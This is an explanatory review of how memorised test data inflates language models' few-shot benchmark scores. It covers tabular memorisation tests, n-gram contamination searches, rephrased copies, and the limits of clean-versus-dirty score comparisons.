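# How memorised test data affects the few-shot scores of language models, and how to separate recall from generalisation

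## What a few-shot score measures and how memorised test data can raise it

Few-shot evaluation is a common way to measure what a large language model can do. A language model is a neural network trained to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. To evaluate one, a researcher writes a prompt with a few solved examples of a task, followed by one unsolved example, and checks whether the model continues with the right answer. The model's accuracy is the share of right answers over a whole test set. Many test sets are also on the web, so the training data may include them. If it does, the model may get an answer right because it has stored that answer, and its accuracy will then overstate how well it would do on new examples of the same task.

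The current use of "few-shot" goes back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues put solved examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt and left the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. They typically used 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as GPT-3's input window could hold. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with only an instruction, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% in the few-shot setting.

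One trivia question rarely contains the answer to another, so most of those seven points presumably came from something other than answers in the demonstrations, such as a better idea of what form the answer should take. The gain therefore doesn't establish that the model learned the task from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues explain in a footnote that their terms are neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises a pattern from training.

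Tables make the problem easier to see, because each row has the same columns and the answer is one of a few labels. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tables such as Adult Income, a set of US census records where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They turned each row into an if-then sentence. A shortened prompt in that style, with invented rows, looks like this:

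```
IF Age = 52, Education = Masters, HoursPerWeek = 50 THEN Income = >50k
IF Age = 23, Education = 11th grade, HoursPerWeek = 30 THEN Income = <=50k
IF Age = 41, Education = Bachelors, HoursPerWeek = 45 THEN Income =
```

The first two lines are demonstrations and the last is the test item. Bordt and colleagues used 20 demonstrations per prompt, picked at random but with labels in the same proportions as in the dataset. They ran the models at temperature 0, where a model outputs its most probable continuation.

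People usually take a high score on such a test to mean that the model can work out how the columns relate to the label, and that it would be about as accurate on a new table of the same kind. Whether this is justified depends on how the model got its answers. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on what benchmark scores can validly show, argues that for many abilities the process matters as much as the correct answer, and that a memorised fragment or closely related information can undermine a result even when the test item itself never leaked.

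### Four routes to a correct answer

Consider the 41-year-old in the last line of the prompt. Suppose the model answers ">50k" and this is correct.

A language model may have recalled its answer to a test item, meaning that it answered from stored knowledge of that item or its dataset. This is a real possibility for well-known tables. Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reproduce the whole of Iris, a classic dataset of flower measurements.

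A model can also score well by using world knowledge. For example, it can learn from ordinary text that income tends to rise with education and working hours, without ever seeing the Adult dataset. Whether this should count against the score depends on the purpose of the test. A bank that wants predictions about new customers would welcome the help, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model learns from examples has to remove it. World knowledge is also sometimes hard to separate from recall. A model could have learned that women on the Titanic survived more often than men from historical accounts or from the many online tutorials on the Titanic dataset.

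A few-shot score can also reflect in-context learning, where the model works out the relation between inputs and answers from the demonstrations. The term "few-shot learning" suggests this ability, but the presence of demonstrations in a prompt is weak evidence for it. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) reports that replacing the labels in the demonstrations with random ones barely lowered accuracy across a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy should drop sharply if the model works out its answers from the pairing of inputs and labels. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes recognising a familiar task, which lets the model apply what it already knows, from learning a new mapping.

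The easiest way to get a high score is to guess the most common class. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, re-examined Tabula-8B, a language model that its developers had trained further on millions of tables. It scored 94.9% on a stroke prediction dataset, but 94.9% of the patients belong to one class, so a program that gave that answer for every patient would score the same. Gorla and Puduppully subtract this baseline from the accuracy and call the difference lift, which is zero here. On a dataset of Uber trips, the model's accuracy was 84.5% and the baseline was 93.2%, so the lift was about minus 9 points. Of the 165 datasets, 65 showed no positive lift. None of the five earlier papers on tabular language models that they surveyed had reported the baseline.

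Lift accounts for guessing, but neither lift nor accuracy can separate the remaining routes to a correct answer, because the model outputs the same few characters whichever route it used. For example, three models could all score 84% on an old census table, and so have the same lift, when one has stored much of the file, another has a sound general grasp of who earns what, and the third is good at extracting rules from demonstrations. The differences appear only when the evaluator changes the test. On a new census, the model that relied on the stored file does worse. If the evaluator replaces the column names with X1, X2 and X3 and rescales the numbers, general knowledge about incomes stops helping too.

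Unlike these three, a real model can use several routes, even on a single item. The demonstrations can also trigger recall. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 usually reproduced more of a dataset's text when the prompt contained other examples from it.

### Contamination, memorisation and overfitting

These words describe different things, though writers on this subject often use them interchangeably. The argument that leaked test data inflates scores depends on all of them.

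**Contamination** is the presence of test data in a model's training data. It does not by itself show what the model learned from that data. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact contamination (copies of test items), semantic contamination (items with the same meaning in other words) and domain-level contamination (other items from the same source, such as the other half of a benchmark after a random split). Training on one half of a benchmark and testing on the other is good practice in conventional machine learning, but it becomes a problem when someone claims that the model needed only a few examples.

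Even exact contamination is hard to define. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, ask whether a whole item must appear word for word in the training data or whether part of it is enough, and whether one appearance among 1.4 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) gives any advantage.

**Memorisation** is a model's ability to reproduce specific training data that it could not have guessed. The condition about guessing matters because a suitable prompt can make a language model produce almost any string, as *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) points out, so the output alone proves little. Tables are useful for detecting memorisation because they contain many measurements that are partly random. For example, a model cannot use knowledge of botany to work out the exact petal width of the next flower in a file. If it consistently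 gets such values right, it must have seen them in training. Recall is the use of memorised data to answer a test item.

**Overfitting to a benchmark** is higher accuracy on test items seen in training than on comparable unseen items. One can measure it directly by putting some benchmark questions into the training data, keeping others out as a holdout, and subtracting one accuracy from the other, as Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*

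Contamination does not always produce memorisation. A model may see a test item once, early in training, and retain no usable trace of it after billions more tokens. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, enough additional training erased the measurable advantage even on questions that the model had seen 144 times. Memorisation does not always raise the score either. Magar and Schwartz (2022) showed in *Data Contamination* that a model can store test labels and still barely use them. A memorised item also does not raise the score if the model would have answered it correctly anyway.

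Benchmark overfitting resembles ordinary overfitting, but it can raise the test score as well as the training score. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's fit to its training data and its fit to test data. A model with a large gap overfits. The gap shows how far the training score overstates the model's performance on new data, but only if the test data is new to the model. The test score on a contaminated benchmark partly measures fit to training data, so comparing it with the training score no longer reveals the full overstatement.

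The textbook gap also averages over all the training data, of which a benchmark is a tiny part. Bordt and colleagues calculate that inserting 10,000 benchmark questions once into the training data of a model with 774 million parameters takes up about half a million of 15.5 billion tokens, or 0.003%. The model could perform very differently on those questions than on unseen ones, and the average over its training data would hardly change.

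A model can memorise its training data and still generalise. The textbook's example is the nearest-neighbour method, which stores every training example and gives each new case the label of the most similar stored one. It makes no errors on its training data, yet under some conditions its predictions on new data approach the best possible as the training data grow. Evidence that a model has stored a test set therefore doesn't show how well it would have scored without storing it.

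When a whole field keeps choosing methods because they do well on one popular benchmark, the methods gradually come to suit that benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* also calls this overfitting, but it can happen without any test item entering the training data, and comparing seen with unseen items would not necessarily reveal it.

### How much of a score is memorisation?

Suppose a model has memorised 40% of the items in a test set and answers 98% of those correctly. On the other 60% its accuracy is 75%. The overall score is

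0.40 × 98% + 0.60 × 75% = 39.2% + 45.0% = 84.2%.

This is 9.2 points above the 75% that the model achieves on items it has not memorised. In general, if *m* is the memorised share, *r* the accuracy on memorised items and *u* the accuracy on the rest, the excess is *m*(*r* − *u*), here 0.40 × 23 points. The effect on the published score therefore depends on the memorised share as well as the 23-point gap in accuracy between the two groups. If the model had memorised only 1% of the items, the same gap would add 0.23 points.

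Singh and colleagues use the same subtraction on real benchmarks. They search the training data for text that overlaps with the test items, set aside the items with too much overlap, and subtract the score on the remaining clean items from the score on the full benchmark. They call the result the estimated performance gain.

The inflation is an estimate because it assumes that, without memorisation, the model would also have scored 75% on the memorised items. If its accuracy on them would have been *c* instead, the true inflation is *m*(*r* − *c*), but *c* can't be determined from the results. All the rows below fit the observed figures of 98%, 75% and 84.2% equally well.

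| Accuracy on the memorised items, had the model not memorised them | Overall score without memorisation | True inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69.0% | 15.2 points |
| 75% | 75.0% | 9.2 points |
| 90% | 81.0% | 3.2 points |
| 98% | 84.2% | none |

If the memorised items are easier than the rest, the simple subtraction overestimates the inflation, and in the extreme case it gives 9.2 points when there is none. If they are harder, it underestimates the inflation.

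Memorised test items are probably often easier than the rest, because a fact that appears all over the web is more likely both to be stored word for word and to be general knowledge. Singh and colleagues warn that an indiscriminate search for the overlap measure with the largest apparent gain may just select easy items. Whole datasets can be easy too. The tables that models have memorised tend to be old teaching examples, and some of these are very easy. In tests by Bordt, Nori and colleagues, logistic regression, a standard statistical method that isn't trained on web text, reached 97% on Iris and 98% on Wine. A language model's high score on Iris is therefore poor evidence that memorisation raised the score, even though the model can recite the file.

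Finding test rows in a model's memory therefore doesn't show whether they changed its score, which needs separate evidence. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), a separate project that measures the effect of leaked test information by experiment, treats exposure and its effect as distinct objects of study. An item may have been in the training data without changing the model's behaviour, and a small stored association may change an answer without leaving an obvious match in the text.

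## Testing whether a model can reproduce a dataset

Evaluators can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so the most direct check for memorisation is to show the model part of a dataset and ask for the rest. Bordt and colleagues designed four such tests for tables and released them as a Python package, tabmemcheck. Most public tables circulate as CSV files, which are text files with one row per line and commas between the values. A model trained on such a file processed its rows as ordinary text in a fixed order, so it may be able to continue the file from a given point.

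Developers train chat models to answer users rather than continue files, so the prompts open with an instruction to act as an autocomplete tool for tables, followed by a few demonstrations of the task. For the header test, the demonstrations come from other datasets, so they contain no information about the table under test. For the other three tests, the published prompts use other rows of the same table, which show the model how the rows are formatted.

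### The four tests

The header test checks whether a model can reproduce the opening rows of a dataset. The prompt contains the column names and the first few rows, and breaks off in the middle of a row. In the published example for Adult, the census table, it stops at "Handlers-cleane", and the model has to continue with "rs", the rest of that row and the rows after it. Bordt and colleagues cut the file in rows 2, 4, 6 and 8 and keep the best of the four completions, which counts as a hit if it gets at least the next row right. The models produced either many correct rows or none. GPT-4 continued Adult for seven rows without an error.

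The row completion test starts at a random place in the file. The published prompts contain 15 consecutive rows, and the model has to produce the next one. Only a row that matches in every character counts as a hit. Repeated hits mean the model has memorised more than the opening of the file.

In the feature completion test, the prompt gives all but one of the values in a random row. The model must supply the missing value exactly, and the order of the rows doesn't matter. The missing value comes from a column where most values are unique, such as the passenger's name in the Titanic table. In the Adult table, it is a census weight called fnlwgt, a number of five or more digits that has little to do with the person's other details.

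The first token test uses the same prompts as row completion but scores only the first token of the next row. A first token is easier to guess than a whole row, so the test needs a baseline. If the rows are in random order, as in Adult, the best guess is always the most common first token. For other files, Bordt and colleagues also train standard statistical models to predict the first token from the preceding rows, and use the highest accuracy from any of these methods as the baseline.

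Each test takes one line of code:

```
tabmemcheck.header_test('adult-train.csv', 'gpt-4-0125-preview')
tabmemcheck.row_completion_test('iris.csv', 'gpt-4-0125-preview', num_queries=25)
```

### How many hits prove memorisation

The tests work because tables contain values that nobody could predict. If a column has 500 equally common values, guessing at random among them would give about 0.5 correct answers in 250 queries. In the Diabetes table of medical measurements, one column holds a score with three decimals, and about two thirds of its values are unique. GPT-4 supplied the exact score for 243 of 250 patients, which good medical knowledge can't explain.

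The same number of correct completions is stronger evidence of memorisation when a dataset has higher entropy, meaning roughly that its values are less predictable. Iris is far more predictable than some tables because its flower measurements have a single decimal place and many rows are near-duplicates of others. A model could complete a few rows by chance or by sensible prediction, but not the 22 of 25 that GPT-4 completed.

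On FICO, a table of credit records, GPT-4 completed 1 of 25 rows correctly. That row was just -9 repeated, and it occurs many times in the file. About 5.6% of FICO's rows are duplicates, so a sample of 25 would contain one or two of them on average, and the hit is not evidence of memorisation. Because of such cases, Bordt and colleagues set no fixed threshold and judged every result by hand, considering both the hits and the table's structure. They classed GPT-3.5's 35 hits in 136 queries on Iris as ambiguous.

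### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Bordt and colleagues ran the tests on 11 tables. Six were on the public web before 2021. The other five were Spaceship Titanic (an invented dataset that the machine learning competition site Kaggle released in 2022), two tables from the 2022 American Community Survey (ACS), a small table of hospital patients (ICU) that the researchers compiled themselves, and FICO, which users can download only after signing an agreement.

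| Dataset | Opening rows known | Rows completed, GPT-3.5 | Rows completed, GPT-4 | Unique values completed, GPT-3.5 | Unique values completed, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | both models | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 238 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Iris | both models | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | no suitable column | no suitable column |
| Wine | both models | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 77 of 178 | 131 of 178 |
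| Diabetes | both models | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 237 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult | both models | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |
| California Housing | both models | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 |
| FICO | neither | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 |
| Spaceship Titanic | neither | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 2 of 250 |
| ICU | neither | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
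| ACS Income | neither | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| ACS Travel | neither | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

Both models could reproduce the opening rows of all six popular tables. For four of the six, they also reproduced material from random places in the file, but for Adult and Housing they could apparently reproduce only the beginning. The first token test results are consistent with this. GPT-4 was right 27% of the time on Adult, against a baseline of 26%, and 96% of the time on Iris, against a baseline of 50%.

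The likely reason is that people often post the first rows of a dataset online. In an earlier version of the study, Bordt and colleagues point out that notebooks on Kaggle and similar sites often print these rows with the command head(). A web search for them finds many pages, while a search for random rows usually finds none. A model would then have seen the opening rows far more often than the rest. In the same version, the researchers report that when they asked GPT-4 to invent new rows for Adult, 11.4% of the results were exact copies of real rows, mostly from the first ten in the file.

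A test set drawn at random from Adult will contain very few of those opening rows. The header test can therefore be positive even when hardly any of the test items are memorised. Only the tests on random rows give an idea of the memorised share.

These results didn't depend much on the model version. A later version of GPT-4 with training data up to December 2023 gave the same results on the memorisation tests as versions whose data ended in 2021.

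### Open models and newer models

Later models don't all show the same pattern as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Bordt and colleagues also ran the header and row completion tests on five open models from 2024. The four largest, with 27 to 405 billion parameters, could reproduce the opening rows of nearly all the popular tables they were tested on. All five could complete random rows from Iris, but the only other clear success with random rows was Gemma 2 on Titanic.

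*When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti et al., 2025) repeated all four tests on Mistral, Qwen and Llama models and on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. No model completed any rows of Adult. The models completed between 0 and 12 rows of Titanic in 250 queries, and between 1 and 182 rows of Iris.

The Iris counts vary erratically with model size. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters completed 109 rows, the one with 14 billion completed 1, and the one with 32 billion completed 182. Differences in how well each model followed the prompt may explain some of this variation. The results also contradict each other, because every model scored zero on the first token test for every table, even though that test uses the row completion prompts and a correct row must begin with the correct token. There was probably a scoring error, so these figures are weak evidence about how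 much newer models have memorised.

Closed models from the intermediate years look more like GPT-4. *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data* (Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen, 2025) ran related tests on 15 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and found more signs of contamination in the closed models than in the open ones. In most model families, the signs increased from one version to the next. The open models were small, with at most 11 billion parameters, so the comparison can't separate the effect of openness from that of size.

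### Why a failed test proves little

Passing one of these tests is strong evidence that a model memorised at least part of the dataset, but failing is much weaker evidence that it memorised none of it. Bordt and colleagues describe the tests as highly significant but of unknown power, meaning that false alarms are rare but nobody knows how often the tests miss memorised data.

In their tests, GPT-3.5 completed only 18 of 250 rows of Diabetes, a result they classed as ambiguous. When they gave it the rest of the row and asked for the missing score, it was right 237 times. An evaluator who ran only the row completion test could have concluded that GPT-3.5 had barely memorised the table.

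The wording of the prompt also affects the result. Ronval and colleagues asked models to list a dataset's columns, once with only the dataset's name and once with some of the columns as a hint. The hint usually led to more detections, though Gemma 2 did worse with it on Titanic. They also suspect that Titanic is easy to extract because every row begins with a passenger number that identifies the row to produce, a kind of key that few tables have.

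Sampling at a temperature above 0 can also hide memorisation. Suppose a row has 20 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 95%. If it samples from those probabilities, it will produce the whole row only 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). At temperature 0 it takes the most probable token at every step and gets the row right every time. Bordt and colleagues therefore ran all the memorisation tests at temperature 0.

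Some chat models decline to recite datasets. Golchin and Surdeanu tried an earlier approach that asks a chat model for the first items of a dataset. GPT-4 gave no items for any of the 14 dataset splits they tried, only details such as the data format, probably because of safety filters against reproducing copyrighted text. Such a refusal is not evidence for or against the dataset having been in the training data.

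Even without these problems, a model that gets zero hits may still have memorised some of the table. If it gets 0 of 250 random rows right, one can be 95% confident that it would reproduce less than about 1.2% of the table with that prompt. With 0 of 25, the limit is about 11%. A better prompt might extract more than these limits.

Asking a model to recognise rows is easier than asking it to recite them, so it can detect weaker memorisation. Silvestri and colleagues hide about a fifth of the columns in a row and ask the model to choose the missing values from five options, so random guessing would score 20%. On the Adult dataset, where no model had completed a row, accuracy was between 44% and 72%. They count a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing, and found contamination on four of eight public tables.

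That bar is too low to establish memorisation. One question published by Silvestri and colleagues describes someone with a professional degree who works 67 hours a week, and asks for the missing age, occupation and capital loss. Only one of the five options has a professional occupation, so readers who have never seen the file would choose it too. The researchers also built artificial rows by drawing each column separately, which destroys the real combinations, and the models still scored 32% to 57% on those. Much of the models' success must therefore come from knowing which values are common or plausible. Silvestri and colleagues also caution that their method can detect contamination but can't rule it out, and it found none in Mushroom, a public dataset from 1981.

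Ronval and colleagues used another recognition test, in which a model has to tell original rows from rows with one swapped value. Gemini 1.5 was right 70% of the time and GPT-4o 60%, while most open models were near the 50% expected from guessing. Here again, a model that has never seen the table may sometimes detect a swapped value because it is implausible.

### Knowing the columns but not the rows

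A model can reproduce information about a dataset, such as its column names, without having memorised its rows. When asked for FICO's column names in an ordinary chat, GPT-4 generated a reply that it couldn't give them because it had never seen the dataset. Bordt and colleagues then prompted it with lists of columns from other datasets and the first column name from FICO. It listed the other 23 names, including NumTrades60Ever2DerogPubRec, so a model's answers about its own training data are unreliable. But the names had probably reached the web through papers and discussions, and GPT-4 failed every test on FICO's rows.

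Models can also learn the statistics of a table. GPT-3.5 generated rows for California Housing whose columns were correlated much as in the real data, yet only 0.1% of the rows were copies. Knowing these statistics may help on a prediction task, but it differs from recalling the answer to a particular test item.

Researchers don't always distinguish familiarity with a dataset from memorisation of it. *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) applied tabmemcheck to GPT-4o and a table of heart patients. GPT-4o recovered the column names and wrote realistic rows, and the paper concludes that it had memorised the dataset. These results show only familiarity, because the rows would have to match those in the file to show memorisation.

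### Completion tests for text benchmarks

Text benchmarks have no columns of random numbers, so it is harder to tell recall from a good guess. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) addresses this by comparing a model's completions under two prompts. The guided prompt names the dataset and the split (training or test), gives the first part of an item and its label, and asks the model to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset. The general prompt asks for a completion without naming the dataset. If the guided completion is closer to the original, the model has presumably seen the dataset.

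They drew ten items from each split and tried two decision rules. Under the first, a split counts as contaminated if the guided completions overlap with the originals significantly more than the general ones do. Under the second, which uses only the guided completions, a split counts as contaminated if GPT-4 judges at least one to be an exact match or at least two to be near-exact. By the second rule, GPT-4 had seen test or validation items from three of the seven datasets: AG News (news articles), XSum (summaries) and WNLI (sentence pairs).

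This rule agreed with two human experts on all 14 splits for GPT-4 and on 13 of 14 for GPT-3.5. The experts applied the same rule to the same outputs, so the agreement shows that GPT-4 can replace a human judge but doesn't show that the verdicts about the training data were right. As a better check, Golchin and Surdeanu deliberately contaminated GPT-3.5 by training it further on items from three datasets that had shown no contamination. It then reproduced at least one item from each dataset exactly.

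Exact matches can still mislead when the missing text is predictable. In one WNLI item, a dog chases a cat up a tree and the first sentence ends with "It waited at the top." With the guided prompt, GPT-4 produced the original second sentence, "The cat waited at the top." With the general prompt, it produced a different, longer sentence. But the original second sentence only replaces "It" with "The cat", so a model that had learned the format of WNLI could have produced it without having been trained on this item.

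For multiple-choice benchmarks, evaluators can hide one of the wrong answers and ask the model to supply it. A model can often work out the correct answer from the question, but usually not the exact wording of a wrong one. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024), Deng and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and found that on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, OpenAI models reproduced the hidden option word for word more than half the time.

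Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, repeated the test with six newer models on 513 MMLU questions. The average rate of exact matches was 14.2%, and Qwen3-235B had the highest, at 21.4%. Reddy and Karmakar prefer a looser measure, which accepts any answer that shares at least half its tokens with the original and gives a rate of 45.8%. They also hid a word in each question, and the models restored it 47.4% of the time. They report signs of memorisation on 72.5% of the questions when they combine the hidden-word test with the looser measure.

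That last figure is almost certainly too high as an estimate of memorisation, because people can often fill in a missing word from the rest of a sentence, and wrong options often share words with the others. DeepSeek-R1's results also look like a formatting problem. It had no exact matches on either task but the highest rate of partial matches, 76.6%, which Reddy and Karmakar interpret as a distributed kind of memorisation. It also scored only 29.2% on ordinary MMLU questions, where guessing gives 25%. A scoring program that couldn't find the answer in the model's long output would produce the same pattern.

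The exact matches are better evidence, but they also need a baseline. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides one by running the test on newly written questions as well as on three existing benchmarks. All three models it tested correctly guessed some hidden options in the new questions, perhaps because the options in a question can follow a pattern, but far fewer than in the existing benchmarks. Only a match rate higher than the rate on new questions suggests memorisation.

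The amount of memorisation also differs between benchmarks. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) hid words chosen to be hard to guess. It found almost no evidence of contamination on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and slight evidence for GPT-4 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.

Recognition tests also exist for text. *Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2025) shows the model an original item alongside three altered versions and asks it to choose the original. The model doesn't have to recite anything, so filters against copying interfere less.

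### A procedure for evaluators

1. Get the version of the file that circulates on the web, with its original column order and number format. Count the duplicate rows and find the column with the most unique values.
2. Run the header test first, at temperature 0. It needs only a handful of queries and was the most sensitive of the four tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
3. Whatever the result, run row completion and feature completion on random rows. With 25 queries of each, one can read every output and see whether the hits are duplicates. Use about 250 for a rate worth reporting. Add the first token test if guessing leaves room for a higher score.
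4. For a text benchmark, compare guided with general prompts and hide wrong answer options. Ten items are enough to detect heavy memorisation, but if a model can reproduce only 5% of the items, a sample of ten will miss all of them 60% of the time.
5. Run the same prompts on comparable data from after the model's training cutoff, to see how many hits guessing produces.
6. Record the exact model version, the date, the temperature, the full prompts, the number of queries and all outputs. Count refusals and badly formatted answers separately from wrong answers. If there are no hits, report "no evidence of memorisation" along with the number of queries, and don't call the dataset unseen on this basis alone.

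## Searching the training data for the test items

Developers search their own models' training data for the test items, and outsiders can do the same for the few models whose training data is public. A match shows contamination directly, so no one has to infer it from the model's output. Developers usually also compare the model's accuracy on items with and without a match to see whether contamination affected the score.

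### Matching word sequences

Evaluators usually search for n-grams, sequences of *n* consecutive words or tokens. They split each test item into all its overlapping sequences of, say, 13 words and look each one up in an index of the training data. A sequence that long rarely occurs twice by chance. Items with a match are labelled "dirty" and the rest "clean".

Brown and colleagues used a 13-word rule for GPT-3. They had tried to remove all overlapping text before training, but a bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. So they compared GPT-3's score on each full benchmark with its score on only the clean items. The rule flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed.

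Many of these flags were false alarms. On three reading comprehension benchmarks, the rule flagged over 90% of the items, but in every overlap the researchers inspected, the training data contained the passage and not the question and its answer. Multiple-choice questions can also match because different questions share the same options. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions with the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

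The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a cruder rule. OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each question, and flagged the question if any of them occurred in the training data. The search ignored the answers, so it could flag a question whose answer was not in the training data. It could also miss a slightly altered copy.

### What developers concluded

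OpenAI concluded that contamination had very little effect on GPT-4's results. On the exams it used, removing the flagged questions raised scores about as often as it lowered them. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the search flagged 25% of the items, and removing them lowered the score from 67.0% to 65.6%. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* reports that the developers of GPT-3 and Google's PaLM had also found mostly small differences.

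The exam results are weaker evidence than they look, because many of the exams had too few questions to show a moderate effect. One maths competition had 25 questions, and the search flagged one of them. Bordt and colleagues note that later researchers often dispute OpenAI's conclusion.

Meta reported much larger effects for some benchmarks in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It counted an item as contaminated if a large enough share of the item's tokens lay in 8-token sequences that also occur in the training data. It then estimated the performance gain from contamination as the full score minus the clean score.

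| Benchmark | Items flagged | Gain, 8B model | Gain, 70B model | Gain, 405B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 55% | 8.5 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 85% | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.3 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 52% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 41% | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 95% | 26.0 | 36.0 | 41.0 |

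These estimates are probably too high, because Meta chose the threshold for each benchmark that gave the largest statistically significant gain. For MMLU, the search flagged so many items at every threshold that Meta could not give an estimate.

The choice of rule matters a great deal. For its previous models, Meta had flagged only 8.4% of HellaSwag and concluded in *Llama 2* (2023) that leaks had raised scores only on HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) repeated the check with its own method and flagged 8.3% of HellaSwag. The largest Llama 2 model was about 6 points more accurate on those items than on the rest, which would add only half a point to the full score. The rule probably explains much of the jump from half a point to 14, but not all of it, because Llama 3's training data was also different.

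### Why clean and dirty items differ in difficulty

The estimated gain is misleading if the flagged and clean items aren't equally hard, and on real benchmarks they often aren't. On the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam, GPT-4 answered 64.1% of the flagged questions correctly and 83.6% of the clean ones. Having seen a question should not make it harder to answer, so either the flagged questions were harder or the gap arose by chance, which is possible with only 100 questions in total.

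Removing the flagged items can also make a test harder, so the score falls even though the model has not memorised any answers. This happened when GPT-3 had to reverse or unscramble words. The search flagged trivial cases such as "kayak", which is the same backwards, and the remaining items were harder on average.

One way to check for such a bias is to run the same comparison on a much smaller model, which can memorise less. GPT-3's score on PiQA was 3 points lower on the clean items, but Brown and colleagues found a similar drop in a model 25 times smaller. Some PiQA writers had copied from web pages, and the researchers suspected that the copied items were simply easier. They couldn't prove this, so they marked the result with an asterisk.

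On PiQA and HellaSwag, the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters gained as much as the one with 405 billion, which suggests that a good part of the gain comes from easier items. This isn't conclusive, since the small model can memorise too and the large one has less room to improve.

The bias is almost certainly large on BIG-Bench Hard. The 405B model scored 85.9% on the full benchmark, so a gain of 41 points means it scored about 45% on the clean items. But the clean items are only 5% of the benchmark and are probably unusual in other ways too.

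### Rephrased copies

An n-gram search misses paraphrased copies of test items. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite a GSM8K problem, changing its opening from "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" to "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day" and making similar changes throughout. The new version requires the same calculation, but a search for ten-word matches doesn't find it. In a test on three MMLU subjects, the ten-word search caught none of the rephrased questions.

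Training on rephrased copies of test items can raise scores substantially. Yang and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters on a rephrased version of the MMLU test set for 16 passes, and its accuracy rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. Few models will ever train this intensively on a test set by accident, so the result shows how much rephrased copies can raise scores rather than their usual effect.

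Rephrased copies do occur in real training data, though. To find them, Yang and colleagues retrieved the training texts closest in meaning to each test item, then had GPT-4 judge whether any of them posed the same problem. They found versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises generated by an OpenAI model.

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran a larger search of this kind on Olmo 3's open training data. They found at least one equivalent item for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set (competitive programming) and for every problem in MBPP (simple Python exercises). They also tested the filters that developers had used for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 itself, and none removed more than 6.5% of these items.

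The 100% for MBPP is less serious than it sounds, because Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as equivalent if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. MBPP asks for things like a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of Python code will contain several such functions, and a model that learned from them has learned some programming. Their clearest finding is that one of Olmo 3's training sets contained word-for-word copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since corrected this.

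Rephrased copies can also make the clean/dirty comparison understate the effect of contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four reworded copies of each problem in one half of MuSR, a set of 250 reasoning problems. They chose this amount to match the rate they had estimated for MBPP in Olmo 3's data. Compared with training without the copies, accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points on the copied half and by 10 to 11 points on the other half. An evaluator who subtracted the accuracy on one half from the accuracy on the other would see only 3 to 6 points of the increase. For Olmo 3, part of the increase arose because the model trained without copies got worse during training.

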